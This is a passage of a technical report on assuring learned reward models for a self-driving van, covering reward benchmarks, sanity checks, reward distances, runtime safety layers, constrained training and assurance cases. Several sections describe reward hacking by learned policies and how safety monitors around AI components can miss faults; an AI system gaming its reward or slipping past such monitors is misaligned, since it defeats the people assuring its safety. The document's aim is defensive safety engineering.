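*R-Align* (2026) gives the clearest example of a failure that reward model benchmarks can miss. It used two reward models with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks to train the same starting policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. A single pair of models can't show how common this failure is.

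Better benchmarks may help a little. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with rankings of the systems built using those models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its own benchmark reached 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while the other two stayed below 0.15. The published values are consistent with a ranking of six models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

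Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give two reasons for the gap. Benchmarks use a fixed collection of answers, but training applies the reward model to whatever the policy currently produces, so accuracy on the benchmark may not carry over to training. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives the policy's likely answers almost the same score, the policy improves very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

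A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. A planner that picks the highest-scoring option, however, is not affected by how close the scores are. An assessor should therefore not apply test results for one use, such as training a policy, to another, such as planning, even when the network is the same.

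All of this evidence comes from language models. Driving differs in many ways, but nothing about it makes pairwise accuracy a more trustworthy guide.

### Eight sanity checks for a driving reward

Developers can also test a reward function by giving it cases whose right answer is obvious. Knox and colleagues propose eight such checks. Failing any of the first five reveals a problem, while failing one of the last three is a warning. The right-hand column applies each check to the van's reward model:

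| Check | What counts as a failure | Use on the van's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive could change which policy is best | Compare plans that have the same outcome but differ in style |
| 2. Preference order | The reward contradicts a clear human consensus about two trajectories | Score a wide pass and a close one |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of a crash than people do | Score a crash, a parked van and a completed trip |
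| 4. Learnable loopholes | The reward encourages bad behaviour seen in trained policies | Score a bad drive and a corrected version of it |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something important has no effect on the reward | Change only the gap and see whether the score changes |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome | Hard to apply, because a neural network has no separately labelled parts |
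| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the trained policy looked good | Ask how often the team retrained the model after watching the van drive |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication omits details such as the reward or the length of a time step | Record the comparisons, the settings and the version |

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to published rewards for automated driving, all written by hand. They examined ten of the 19 publications closely, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate how the reward would score a crash. Seven of the nine rewards scored a drive that crashes halfway to its destination higher than leaving the car parked. All ten rewards lacked at least one attribute that Knox and colleagues considered important, such as passenger experience. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

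The check on risk tolerance asks how likely a successful trip must be before the reward favours driving over staying parked. If that probability is p, then

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful 5-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. The formula gives p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, driving scores the same as staying parked when there is one crash every 52.5 kilometres. Raising that distance to a million kilometres would require a penalty of about two million.

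Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often would count as acceptable. One of the rewards was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The low crash penalties in the others might be easier to excuse if they were only an aid to training, since a harsh penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a better policy, or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value during training.

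According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all the checks also work on learned rewards, because they don't depend on where a reward came from. The exception is the check for trial-and-error design, although Knox and colleagues note that a learned reward can overfit in a similar way. In practice, the checks that compare trajectories carry over best, because a tester needs only the scores. The checks on shaping and redundancy assume that someone can read the reward, so a tester has to apply them to a neural network indirectly, through experiments.

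The check on risk tolerance may be even harder for a learned reward to pass. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose an option with a ten-point lead 99.995% of the time, so once the parked van leads the crash by ten points, training does almost nothing to widen the gap. If a completed trip leads the parked van by three points, crashing once for every 3.3 completed trips scores the same as staying parked. The model could learn perfectly that every viewer prefers the parked van to the crash without learning how much worse the crash is. The team could ask viewers to compare small risks of a crash instead, but people find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

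### Distances between reward functions

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of an error, so several researchers have proposed ways to measure the distance between a learned reward and the true one. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the weight given to later rewards. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC, a method for comparing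 reward functions, ignores differences in scale, constant shifts and shaping.

The calculation has two steps. The first converts each reward to a standard form from which any shaping has gone. The second takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on that distribution, and 1 means they are exact opposites. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

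If each of the 1,000 trajectories is a single step, so that there is no shaping to remove, and all have equal weight, the correlation between the learned scores and the true values is 0.03 and the distance is 0.70. A reward model with 99.8% pairwise accuracy is therefore almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated one. But the distance falls to 0.17 if the dangerous trajectory has a weight of one in a million, and to zero if the coverage distribution leaves it out.

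Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward designed to exploit it. In a simple maze, their "Mirage" reward matches the true one everywhere except at one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on an expert's routes, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005. Measured on random movement, it was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 of a reward learned from preferences. A policy trained on Mirage nevertheless scored −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference-learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. A mixture of expert and random movement visited the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

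EPIC distance provably bounds regret, but the bound is proportional to a factor K, which measures how much more likely a transition is under the optimal policies than under the coverage distribution. In the 1,000-trajectory example, the planner always chooses a trajectory with a weight of 1/1,000 in the coverage distribution, so K is at least 1,000 and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

Later measures address other weaknesses. EPIC's first step evaluates the reward on transitions that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these transitions lie outside a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it, while their STARC measures give both. Unlike EPIC, STARC measures depend on how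 the environment responds to actions, so using them for a city street means trusting a simulator.

None of these measures solves the van's main problem, which is that nobody has the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and treating agreement between different methods as some evidence of correctness. But if every method uses the same 10,000 comparisons, they could all undervalue cyclists in the same way. A safer use of the measures is to find the distance between this month's reward model and last month's, both overall and in scenes with cyclists. The team could use a large distance to decide where to look, but not to judge which version is better.

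### A correct reward and the wrong policy

Testing only the finished policy can miss errors in the reward model. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is available, the policy chooses it and passes every test. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst outcome. Poor test results are also ambiguous, because the cause could be a bad reward or training that failed to optimise a good one.

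Testing only the reward can miss faults in the policy. A policy can score highly in training under a correct reward without learning to pursue what the reward measures. If two aims always go together in training, a policy that learned either one gets the same reward. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the policy then competently pursues the wrong aim in a new situation.

Suppose the van's developers have corrected their reward model, so that it always scores close passes low, and use it to train two policies in simulation. Every simulated cyclist rides in a painted cycle lane. One policy learns to stay 1.5 metres from cyclists, and the other learns to stay well clear of painted lanes. Both keep the same gap and earn the same reward throughout training. On a street without a cycle lane, the second policy passes a cyclist at 70 centimetres. The reward model would give that pass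 a very low score, but the van doesn't run the reward model, and no test of it would have revealed the policy's fault.

Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments show that a reward can transfer to a changed environment even when a policy trained on it does not. When they moved the wall, policies trained in the original maze ran straight into it, while new policies trained in the changed maze on the same true reward did well. The old policies might have learned the wrong aim or just memorised a route. Which of these happened affects how a safety engineer would fix the problem, but either way the policy needs its own tests in changed conditions.

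A run-time objective is less exposed to this problem because the planner looks up the scores for each decision instead of relying on what was learned from them in training. Developers who use a training-time objective need to test the reward model before training and the policy afterwards. The policy tests should separate things that always occurred together in the simulator, for example by putting cyclists on streets without cycle lanes and cycle lanes on streets without cyclists.

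## Safeguards against a wrong objective

Testing can reveal faults in a reward model, but no test covers every plan a planner might find. Engineers have long handled components they can't fully check by leaving them unassured and putting something simpler around them that they can assure. Self-driving companies already do this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative driving model. If the van had a layer that reliably stopped close passes, its developers would not have to prove that the reward model was right about cyclists.

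### Three architectures in TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 describes three ways to protect a system from its AI component, and notes that one of them can be sufficient.

In the switching architecture, a monitor hands control to a back-up built without AI when it detects a problem. The monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data. For the van, only 20 of the 10,000 training pairs showed a cyclist, so a sensitive monitor would hand over control whenever a cyclist appeared, and a less sensitive one would fail to flag the van passing too close. The monitor could instead use the model's own confidence, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. The remaining option is to check the output against a known boundary. The van's boundary has to be set in metres rather than as a score, because a dangerous plan can have an excellent score.

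Redundancy means combining several models, for example by voting. TR 5469 suggests making them diverse by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and formulations of the problem. For reward models, different viewers and clips probably matter more than different network designs, because five networks trained on the same comparisons could all undervalue cyclists.

A supervision function calculates a safe range of actions and keeps the AI within it. TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can leave the system just imitating the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI. It also says that limiting each command is not enough for a machine with momentum. Engineers therefore use control theory to find a set of states that the machine can always stay inside. For the van, this means never starting a pass that it could neither finish nor abandon safely.

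### One constraint for the van

Suppose the van's developers choose a supervision function and write this rule for passing a cyclist:

minimum gap in metres = 1.5 + 0.02 × max(0, v − 30)

where v is the van's speed in km/h. The rule requires 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 km/h and 1.9 metres at 50 km/h. Before the planner may choose a plan, a conventional program checks the gap along its whole length. With a cyclist ahead and a car in the opposite lane, the check might go like this:

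| Plan | Passing speed | Gap | Minimum gap | Learned score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 40 km/h | 0.7 m | 1.7 m | 1.5 | Rejected |
| Wait, then pass quickly | 50 km/h | 1.6 m | 1.9 m | 1.2 | Rejected |
| Wait, then pass slowly | 30 km/h | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 | Chosen |
| Stay behind the cyclist | – | – | – | 0.4 | Allowed |

The reward model still scores the close pass higher, but the van makes the slow, wide one because it has the highest score among the plans left. If the program rejects every pass, the van stays behind the cyclist.

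### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when everything works. The van's close pass is a failure of nominal safety.

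RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, into formulas. For two vehicles driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B))

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear vehicle and v₂ the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate by up to a in that time, and then brakes by at least b. The front vehicle brakes by at most B. If the distance falls below d, the rear vehicle must respond in this way until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that it will then never hit the front vehicle, provided that the assumptions hold and the front vehicle doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 formal verification study, has since produced safety theorems for vehicles travelling in the same and opposite directions.

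The guarantee depends on the parameters. If both vehicles travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 26 metres. If the developers assume that the vehicle in front could stop instantly, the distance rises to about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this extreme assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and argue that regulators should help set the values.

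RSS also has a formula for sideways distance. Suppose the van and the cyclist could each drift towards the other at 0.5 m/s² for one second and then correct at 1 m/s². Each would move 37.5 centimetres, so with a margin of 10 centimetres the safe distance is 85 centimetres. The formula does not include forward speed, so with these settings RSS would allow a pass at 90 centimetres at either 20 or 60 km/h. The van's own rule is stricter because its developers want to prevent frightening passes as well as collisions.

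### What the constraint buys

With the constraint, the developers have to argue that the van never carries out a plan that breaks the rule, instead of arguing that the reward model scores plans correctly near cyclists. This is much easier, because engineers can read the constraint program, trace it to the hazard and test it with invented plans that have any score. The hazard analysis rated the close pass ASIL D, and a team can develop a short conventional program to that level. The developers can also retrain the reward model every month without rewriting this argument. Since the constraint protects the cyclist, they have a better case for placing the reward model at usage level C.

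The second van, which learned to drive by imitation, could use the same program. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) study a safety layer of this kind. If an action fails the check, the layer sends the broken constraints back to the learned system, which proposes another action. If that action also fails, the layer takes a safe action of its own. They prove that the final action is always safe, whatever system proposes the actions, if three assumptions hold: the check never approves an unsafe action, the layer always has a safe action that leads to another state with a safe action, and the vehicle stays within the conditions engineers designed the layer for.

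A planner with a learned objective has a small advantage when a plan is rejected. It has already ranked the alternatives, so it can move to the next one, whereas a policy that proposes a single trajectory has to produce another or accept the fallback.

### Perception, fallbacks and unstated hazards

A rule about cyclists works only if the van can locate them. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional laser-based detector, which provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the vehicle. Extending it to crossing traffic remains an open problem.

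The detector can establish that something is there but not what it is. This is a serious problem for the van because a gap of 70 centimetres is acceptable for a parked car but dangerous for a cyclist. If the developers apply the cyclist rule to every obstacle, the van will be unable to use many narrow streets. If they rely on a neural network to recognise cyclists, their ASIL D program depends on an output that they cannot assure to the same level. Bansal and colleagues show that a safety layer can use a learned output without weakening its guarantee if that output is independent of the function being checked. Lane detection met this condition in their system, but the label "cyclist" may not, because it often comes from the same network that detects the obstacle.

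A developer can also use AI for the safety layer itself. Waymo (2026) describes its validation layer as a separate, AI-based system. TR 5469 permits this, but developers should justify how independent the monitor is from the system it checks. Such a layer may work very well, but developers then need evidence for two learned components.

The constraint also needs a safe fallback. Staying behind a cyclist is usually safe, but stopping in a fast lane may not be. Handing control to a person can also be unsafe. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know about black ice and takes control because the automated system seems to be driving too carefully. A remote operator could make the same mistake with a van waiting behind a cyclist.

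Finally, the constraint covers only the hazard that its authors had in mind, so it does nothing for a wheelchair user in the road.

### Driving at the edge of every limit

Suppose the errors in each van's gap measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The second van copies drivers who usually leave 1.8 metres, so at low speed its true gap falls below 1.5 metres only about once in 740 passes. The first van aims for exactly 1.5 metres when that saves time, so about half of those passes will be closer than the rule allows. To match the second van's error rate, the developers would have to require a measured gap of 1.8 metres.

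The true rate could be worse than half. If many plans are near the limit, the planner will tend to accept the ones whose gap the sensors have overestimated, because the check fails to reject those close passes. The same applies to following distance, speed and braking. A van at the limit on all of them breaks no rule but has no room for anyone else's mistake.

### How often limits intervene and what gets through

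*AutoAgent0* (2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. It adds rule-based checks to existing driving models and tests them on simulated routes with unusual hazards, such as animals crossing the road. The developers added the parts one at a time to a learned planner called SparseDriveV2:

| System | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
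| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | – |
| With rule-based checks | 0.095 | 60.0% | Not reported |
| With better perception for the checks | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |

The checks alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, a very good result for a safeguard that leaves the planner unchanged. They also lowered the success rate slightly, because when the vehicle had no acceptable plan, it could only brake. In the third row, the system triggered about once every 18 metres. The routes were deliberately difficult, so ordinary driving should need far fewer interventions, but the system is still more than a rarely used emergency measure.

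The last row gives the results for a more ambitious fallback, in which a vision-language model chose manoeuvres such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, and the rules checked them. More routes succeeded than with braking, but collisions almost tripled. In a separate timing test, the model took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer, which is too long for a van already alongside a cyclist. When the developers replaced the system's perception with perfect information from the simulator, the success rate rose to 90.3% and collisions fell to 0.110 per route.

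The same work compared RSS with other safeguards on 160 routes. RSS raised the overall driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. These figures are weak evidence against RSS, because the test system replaced the planner's trajectory only when the alternative scored higher. In one scene with crossing animals, RSS requested braking, but the planner's own trajectory scored higher and the vehicle kept going. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. The van's developers should therefore let the constraint reject a plan outright, whatever score the reward model gives it.

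Many failures remain in other driving results. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), a layer that refines a planner's output reduced collisions on 220 simulated routes from 117 to 97. On a set of 36 routes, removing the layer's feasibility test increased collisions from 10 to 17. *DriveSafer* (2026) combined map-based checks with training that penalised unsafe plans, and reduced the cases that scored zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Because it used both, the result doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

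A safety layer can also cause problems by intervening needlessly. Bansal and colleagues tested vehicles with and without a safety layer, using an obstacle that the learned system missed. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the unprotected vehicle hit it in all ten runs, and the protected vehicles always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the unprotected vehicle finished every run, but a vehicle whose safety layer lacked lane information finished only one in ten. With lane information, it finished seven.

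In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied learned filters for a simulated ball that must roll through a maze without touching the walls or a movable block. They set each filter's threshold so that it should accept at most about 2% of dangerous actions. One filter, which used the planner's own internal representation of the camera images, accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall but 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block. The representation had not retained the block's position, so the filter could not react to it. A filter with its own image encoder accepted only 2.9% of the actions made dangerous by the block, and refused about half as many safe actions as the first filter.

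With the separate encoder, the ball reached its goal in 72% of attempts, the same as without a filter. The share of attempts that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The filter braked at least once in 57% of attempts. Even a filter given the exact positions of the ball and block braked in half of them, so poor perception does not fully explain the frequent braking.

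The 2% limit came from random actions in recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the limit to actions that a planner proposes. That extension matters a great deal for the van because its planner does not choose plans at random.

### Constrained training

Developers can also apply a constraint while they train a policy. They keep the reward model for what the policy should achieve and write a separate cost function for what it should avoid. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

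J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. For the van, the cost could be 1 for every pass that breaks the cyclist rule and 0 otherwise.

A common way to solve this is to train on R − λC and increase the weight λ while the cost C is above the limit. This is better than a fixed penalty because the weight can keep rising until the policy meets the limit. The reward model gives the close pass 1.5 and the wide one 1, so a fixed penalty of 1 on the close pass would reverse their order. But if next month's reward model gives the close pass 2.5, the same penalty will be too small.

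Imrie and colleagues suggest this approach in AMLAS-RL and recommend identifying early which safety requirements conflict with the main goal. In their example, the requirements to avoid unsafe zones and to avoid the obstacle both conflict with it. The obstacle requirement rules out a collision on any mission "with probability of 0.1". This presumably means at most a 10% chance of collision, but written constraints need checking too, because an engineer could read this one differently and train the policy to the wrong limit.

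In constrained training, the limit applies to an average. If the developers allow one close pass per 1,000 overtakes, the policy may make all its close passes on one narrow street where passing close saves the most time. The policy could also meet the limit in the simulator and break it on a real road. Constrained training can reduce how often the run-time check has to act, but it doesn't replace that check.

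*Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, by Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, proposed a stricter version in 2017. They argued that complex safety requirements are hard to express as rewards, and that finding the right size for a penalty takes trial and error. In their method, engineers build a simplified model of the task, use mathematical verification to find safe strategies in it, and turn one of these into rules that restrict what the learner may do. The guarantee carries over to the real task only if the simplified model is accurate. Engineers must also write down the safety requirements, as they must for the van's constraint.

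### TR 5469 on reward hacking

TR 5469 addresses wrong rewards directly in a short passage on "reward hacking algorithms". Its example is the camera system that follows people it has already detected instead of sweeping its whole area. The passage suggests two remedies.

One remedy is a second, independent system that verifies the first system's "reward claims" and learns to counter it. For the camera, a second sensor could count distinct people, so that following one person added no extra reward. This works because the second system measures something different from the first. The van is harder to check because no sensor can confirm that a plan deserves a score of 1.5. An independent system could measure the gap, but someone would have to decide what gap is acceptable, and the developers have already written that rule. If the checking system kept learning on the road, it would also violate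 the scheme, which allows only offline learning at every usage level except D.

The other remedy is to "pre-train a decoupled reward function based solely on the desired outcome". Decoupling helps because a system that calculates its own reward may learn to influence the calculation, and a reward function fixed in advance is harder to tamper with. However, if developers pre-train the reward function from data, it is a learned objective and can be wrong before policy training begins.

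The van's reward model already fits most of this description, since its developers trained it in advance and the planner can't change it, but it still scores the close pass higher. Basing it "solely on the desired outcome" might not help either. If that outcome is a prompt delivery without a collision, a van can achieve it while passing a cyclist at 70 centimetres.

The passage sets no test for the new reward function. It does not specify what data developers should use, how accurate the function must be or who should check it. A useful minimum test would be to optimise a policy against the function and judge the result by a separate measure. For the camera, that measure could be the longest time any part of the area goes unwatched.

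The developers could also turn that measure into a constraint that requires the camera to view every part of the area at least once every 30 seconds. This would be a great improvement, but a camera with the original reward would probably follow one person for as long as it could, sweep the rest of the area as quickly as possible, and return to that person.

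## What evidence assurance cases require

By the time the van's developers have designed their safeguards, they have a hazard analysis, a list of requirements, training data records and test reports. To build the assurance case, they start with a claim, such as "the van keeps a safe distance from cyclists", break it into smaller claims and support each one with evidence.

A learned policy fits the structure of an assurance case fairly well, because most of the claims concern what the machine does. With a learned objective, developers must also claim that the objective favours the right behaviour, and support that claim with evidence other than the objective's own scores.

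### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS as the first methodology for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The paper's main example is an object detector for a self-driving car, and it also reports uses in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. AMLAS has six stages, and at the end of each one developers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have collected. If a requirement does not hold, they go back to an earlier stage.

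AMLAS-RL, the adaptation by Imrie and colleagues for policies trained by reward, keeps the six stages but changes some of the evidence:

| Stage | Main evidence in AMLAS-RL | Where the reward function comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | It doesn't |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build to | Engineers ask which requirements would be hard to express as a reward |
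| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | The team may track it to see whether learning is progressing |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | The team designs it and records it in the log |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | Testers look for signs of reward hacking in the policy |
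| 6. Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log may reveal reward hacking in operation |

The largest change is in the third stage, which in AMLAS produces data sets for training, testing and verification. A reinforcement learning system generates its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets with the three plans. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while building the system.

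Imrie and colleagues treat a rising reward as evidence that the policy is learning something, but little more. They want verifiers to use measures specific to the problem. A policy that exploits a bad reward should then fail a test measured in metres or seconds. Their example of reward hacking is a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

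However, none of the stages they describe includes setting safety requirements for the reward function or verifying it separately from the policy. If the policy fails its tests, the team can't tell whether the reward function caused the failure. A policy can also pass despite a mistake in the reward function, and that mistake can stay in the log until someone trains the next policy on it. The method also lets a team train several candidates on different reward functions and keep the best one. The log should include the rejected reward functions because a reviewer needs to know how much trial and error went into the final choice.

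A team with a learned reward could apply ordinary AMLAS to the reward model and then AMLAS-RL to the policy. It would enter the reward model and its known weaknesses in the fourth stage of AMLAS-RL.

### A vehicle that passes on average

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. Its policy takes in 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and an obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. On at least 60% of missions, it must reach its destination before the energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

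The developers ran 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The verification team ran 500 more, then another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also used data from 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and calculated the same quantities from the model.

| Measure | Limit | Internal trials | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
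|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle misses the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it has failed verification and advise the team to return to the third stage and reconsider its plans. The independent team was useful here, because a project that ran only random trials would have approved this vehicle.

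An assessor should be stricter about the passes, though. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could easily be from 57% to 63%, so the result doesn't establish that it is at least 60%. The 57.6% near the obstacle comes from 250 trials and is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 64%.

The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time on each mission, but the tests report an average. If a quarter of the missions spent 50 timesteps in unsafe zones and the rest spent four, the average would be 15.5, and a quarter of the loads would have been at risk. Finally, 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so the percentage must be wrong or come from a different number of trials.

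### Reading the reward function

The paper prints the vehicle's reward at timestep t as

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ, where rₜ = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

D is the distance to the goal, so r rewards the vehicle for getting closer. The penalty c is −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision.

Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed rewards the vehicle for hitting the obstacle and for every timestep it spends in an unsafe zone. Training episodes last up to 500 timesteps. Unless β is large, the vehicle would score highest by sitting in an unsafe zone for most of the episode, which earns close to 50 points, and then driving into the obstacle for another 10.

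The sign error is probably only in the paper and not in the code, because successful missions kept increasing during training while collisions rose much more slowly. But the properties that the verification team gave its model checker contain a similar slip. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival at the goal as state 3, yet the printed properties require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. On paper, a vehicle that usually crashes and seldom arrives would earn a high reward and pass the formal check. These slips would matter in a real project, where an assessor may have only the documents to go on.

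With the sign corrected, a reviewer can compare the reward with each safety requirement before any training takes place.

Take collisions. The paper calls β a discount factor, but in the formula it sets how much progress is worth, and no value appears with it. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away. Progress over a complete trip adds up to 3β, whatever the route. If a collision, with probability p, would end the trip before the vehicle made any progress, the reward favours setting off over staying put when

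3β(1 − p) > 10p

With β = 1, that holds for any collision risk up to 23%, more than twice the required limit. Lowering the break-even point to 10% would require a β of about 0.37 or a larger penalty. The developers may well have chosen a suitable value, but the safety case should show that they did.

The reward doesn't reflect the limit of 20 timesteps, because the 21st timestep in an unsafe zone incurs the same 0.1 penalty as the first. One collision incurs the same penalty as 100 timesteps in a zone, so eight extra timesteps are penalised as much as an eight-percentage-point rise in the chance of a collision. A policy may therefore earn more reward by cutting through an unsafe zone to avoid the obstacle. The results near the obstacle fit this explanation but don't prove it. Time in unsafe zones was about 50% longer there than in the random trials, while collisions stayed under their limit.

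The reward also doesn't account for energy use. A trip of 80 timesteps receives the same reward as one of 400, apart from any discount the learning algorithm applies to later rewards. In the internal trials, about 32% of missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units on average, so many of the vehicles that ran out were probably stuck or wandering. A reviewer who noticed the omission could have suggested a small penalty per timestep.

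A reviewer can work out the trade-offs in the van's reward model by using it to score pairs of plans, even though the model has no formula to read. For example, the reviewer can find how many seconds a plan must save to offset leaving a cyclist ten centimetres less space, and whether that figure changes at 50 km/h or in the rain. A page of such figures would be good evidence for an assurance case because someone who knew nothing about neural networks could read it and object.

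### Guidance that puts the reward in the argument

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, give the reward a more prominent place in their safety argument for a system that keeps learning while it operates. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The supporting claims are that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour safely in response to a reward or a punishment, and that if it can't, it can move safely into a fail-safe state that is itself safe.

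In this argument, the choice of reward and cost supports the claims about the current configuration and about safe changes. Bragg and Habli point out that the system brings little benefit if this choice is too protective and that the risk rises if it is too liberal. They also ask whose values the system should embody, and connect the answer to what "acceptable" means in the top claim. For the van, the people who compared the clips are part of that answer, so their recruitment records are evidence about the definition of safety as well as about data quality.

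The argument's weakness is that it contains no evidence. Bragg and Habli leave verification and validation for later work, so a developer learns that the reward needs support but not what evidence would count. They also raise the possibility, which they call highly contentious, that a learning system might produce and update its own safety case. For a learned objective, this would be a bad idea unless the evidence came from a source other than the objective itself. If the van's reward model scored close passes highly and the safety case updated itself from those scores each month, every close pass would strengthen the case.

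The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, offers more practical guidance in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. The club expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to argue that it needs only light treatment in their project. Version 4 (2024) has the same stated aims.

The 2022 version treats a reward function as a kind of requirement. It discusses the reward under the objective for developers to measure performance objectively, because the reward captures the desired performance. It also warns against loopholes that lead to reward hacking. The guidance classes a simulator presenting the wrong reward for what happened as a data problem, and a reward that inaccurately expresses what people want as a requirements problem.

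The van's safety case needs one test of whether the model correctly predicts the viewers' choices and another of whether the viewers judged the gap correctly.

Some of the club's other suggestions are less useful for a learned objective:

- Developers could train in one simulator and evaluate in another, so that the policy can't profit from the same flaw twice. This is expensive, and if both simulators use the same reward model, they share its mistakes.
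- A monitor could compare the reward function in operation with the one from training. This would catch corrupted memory or the wrong file version, but the van's reward model would match perfectly and still overrate the close pass.
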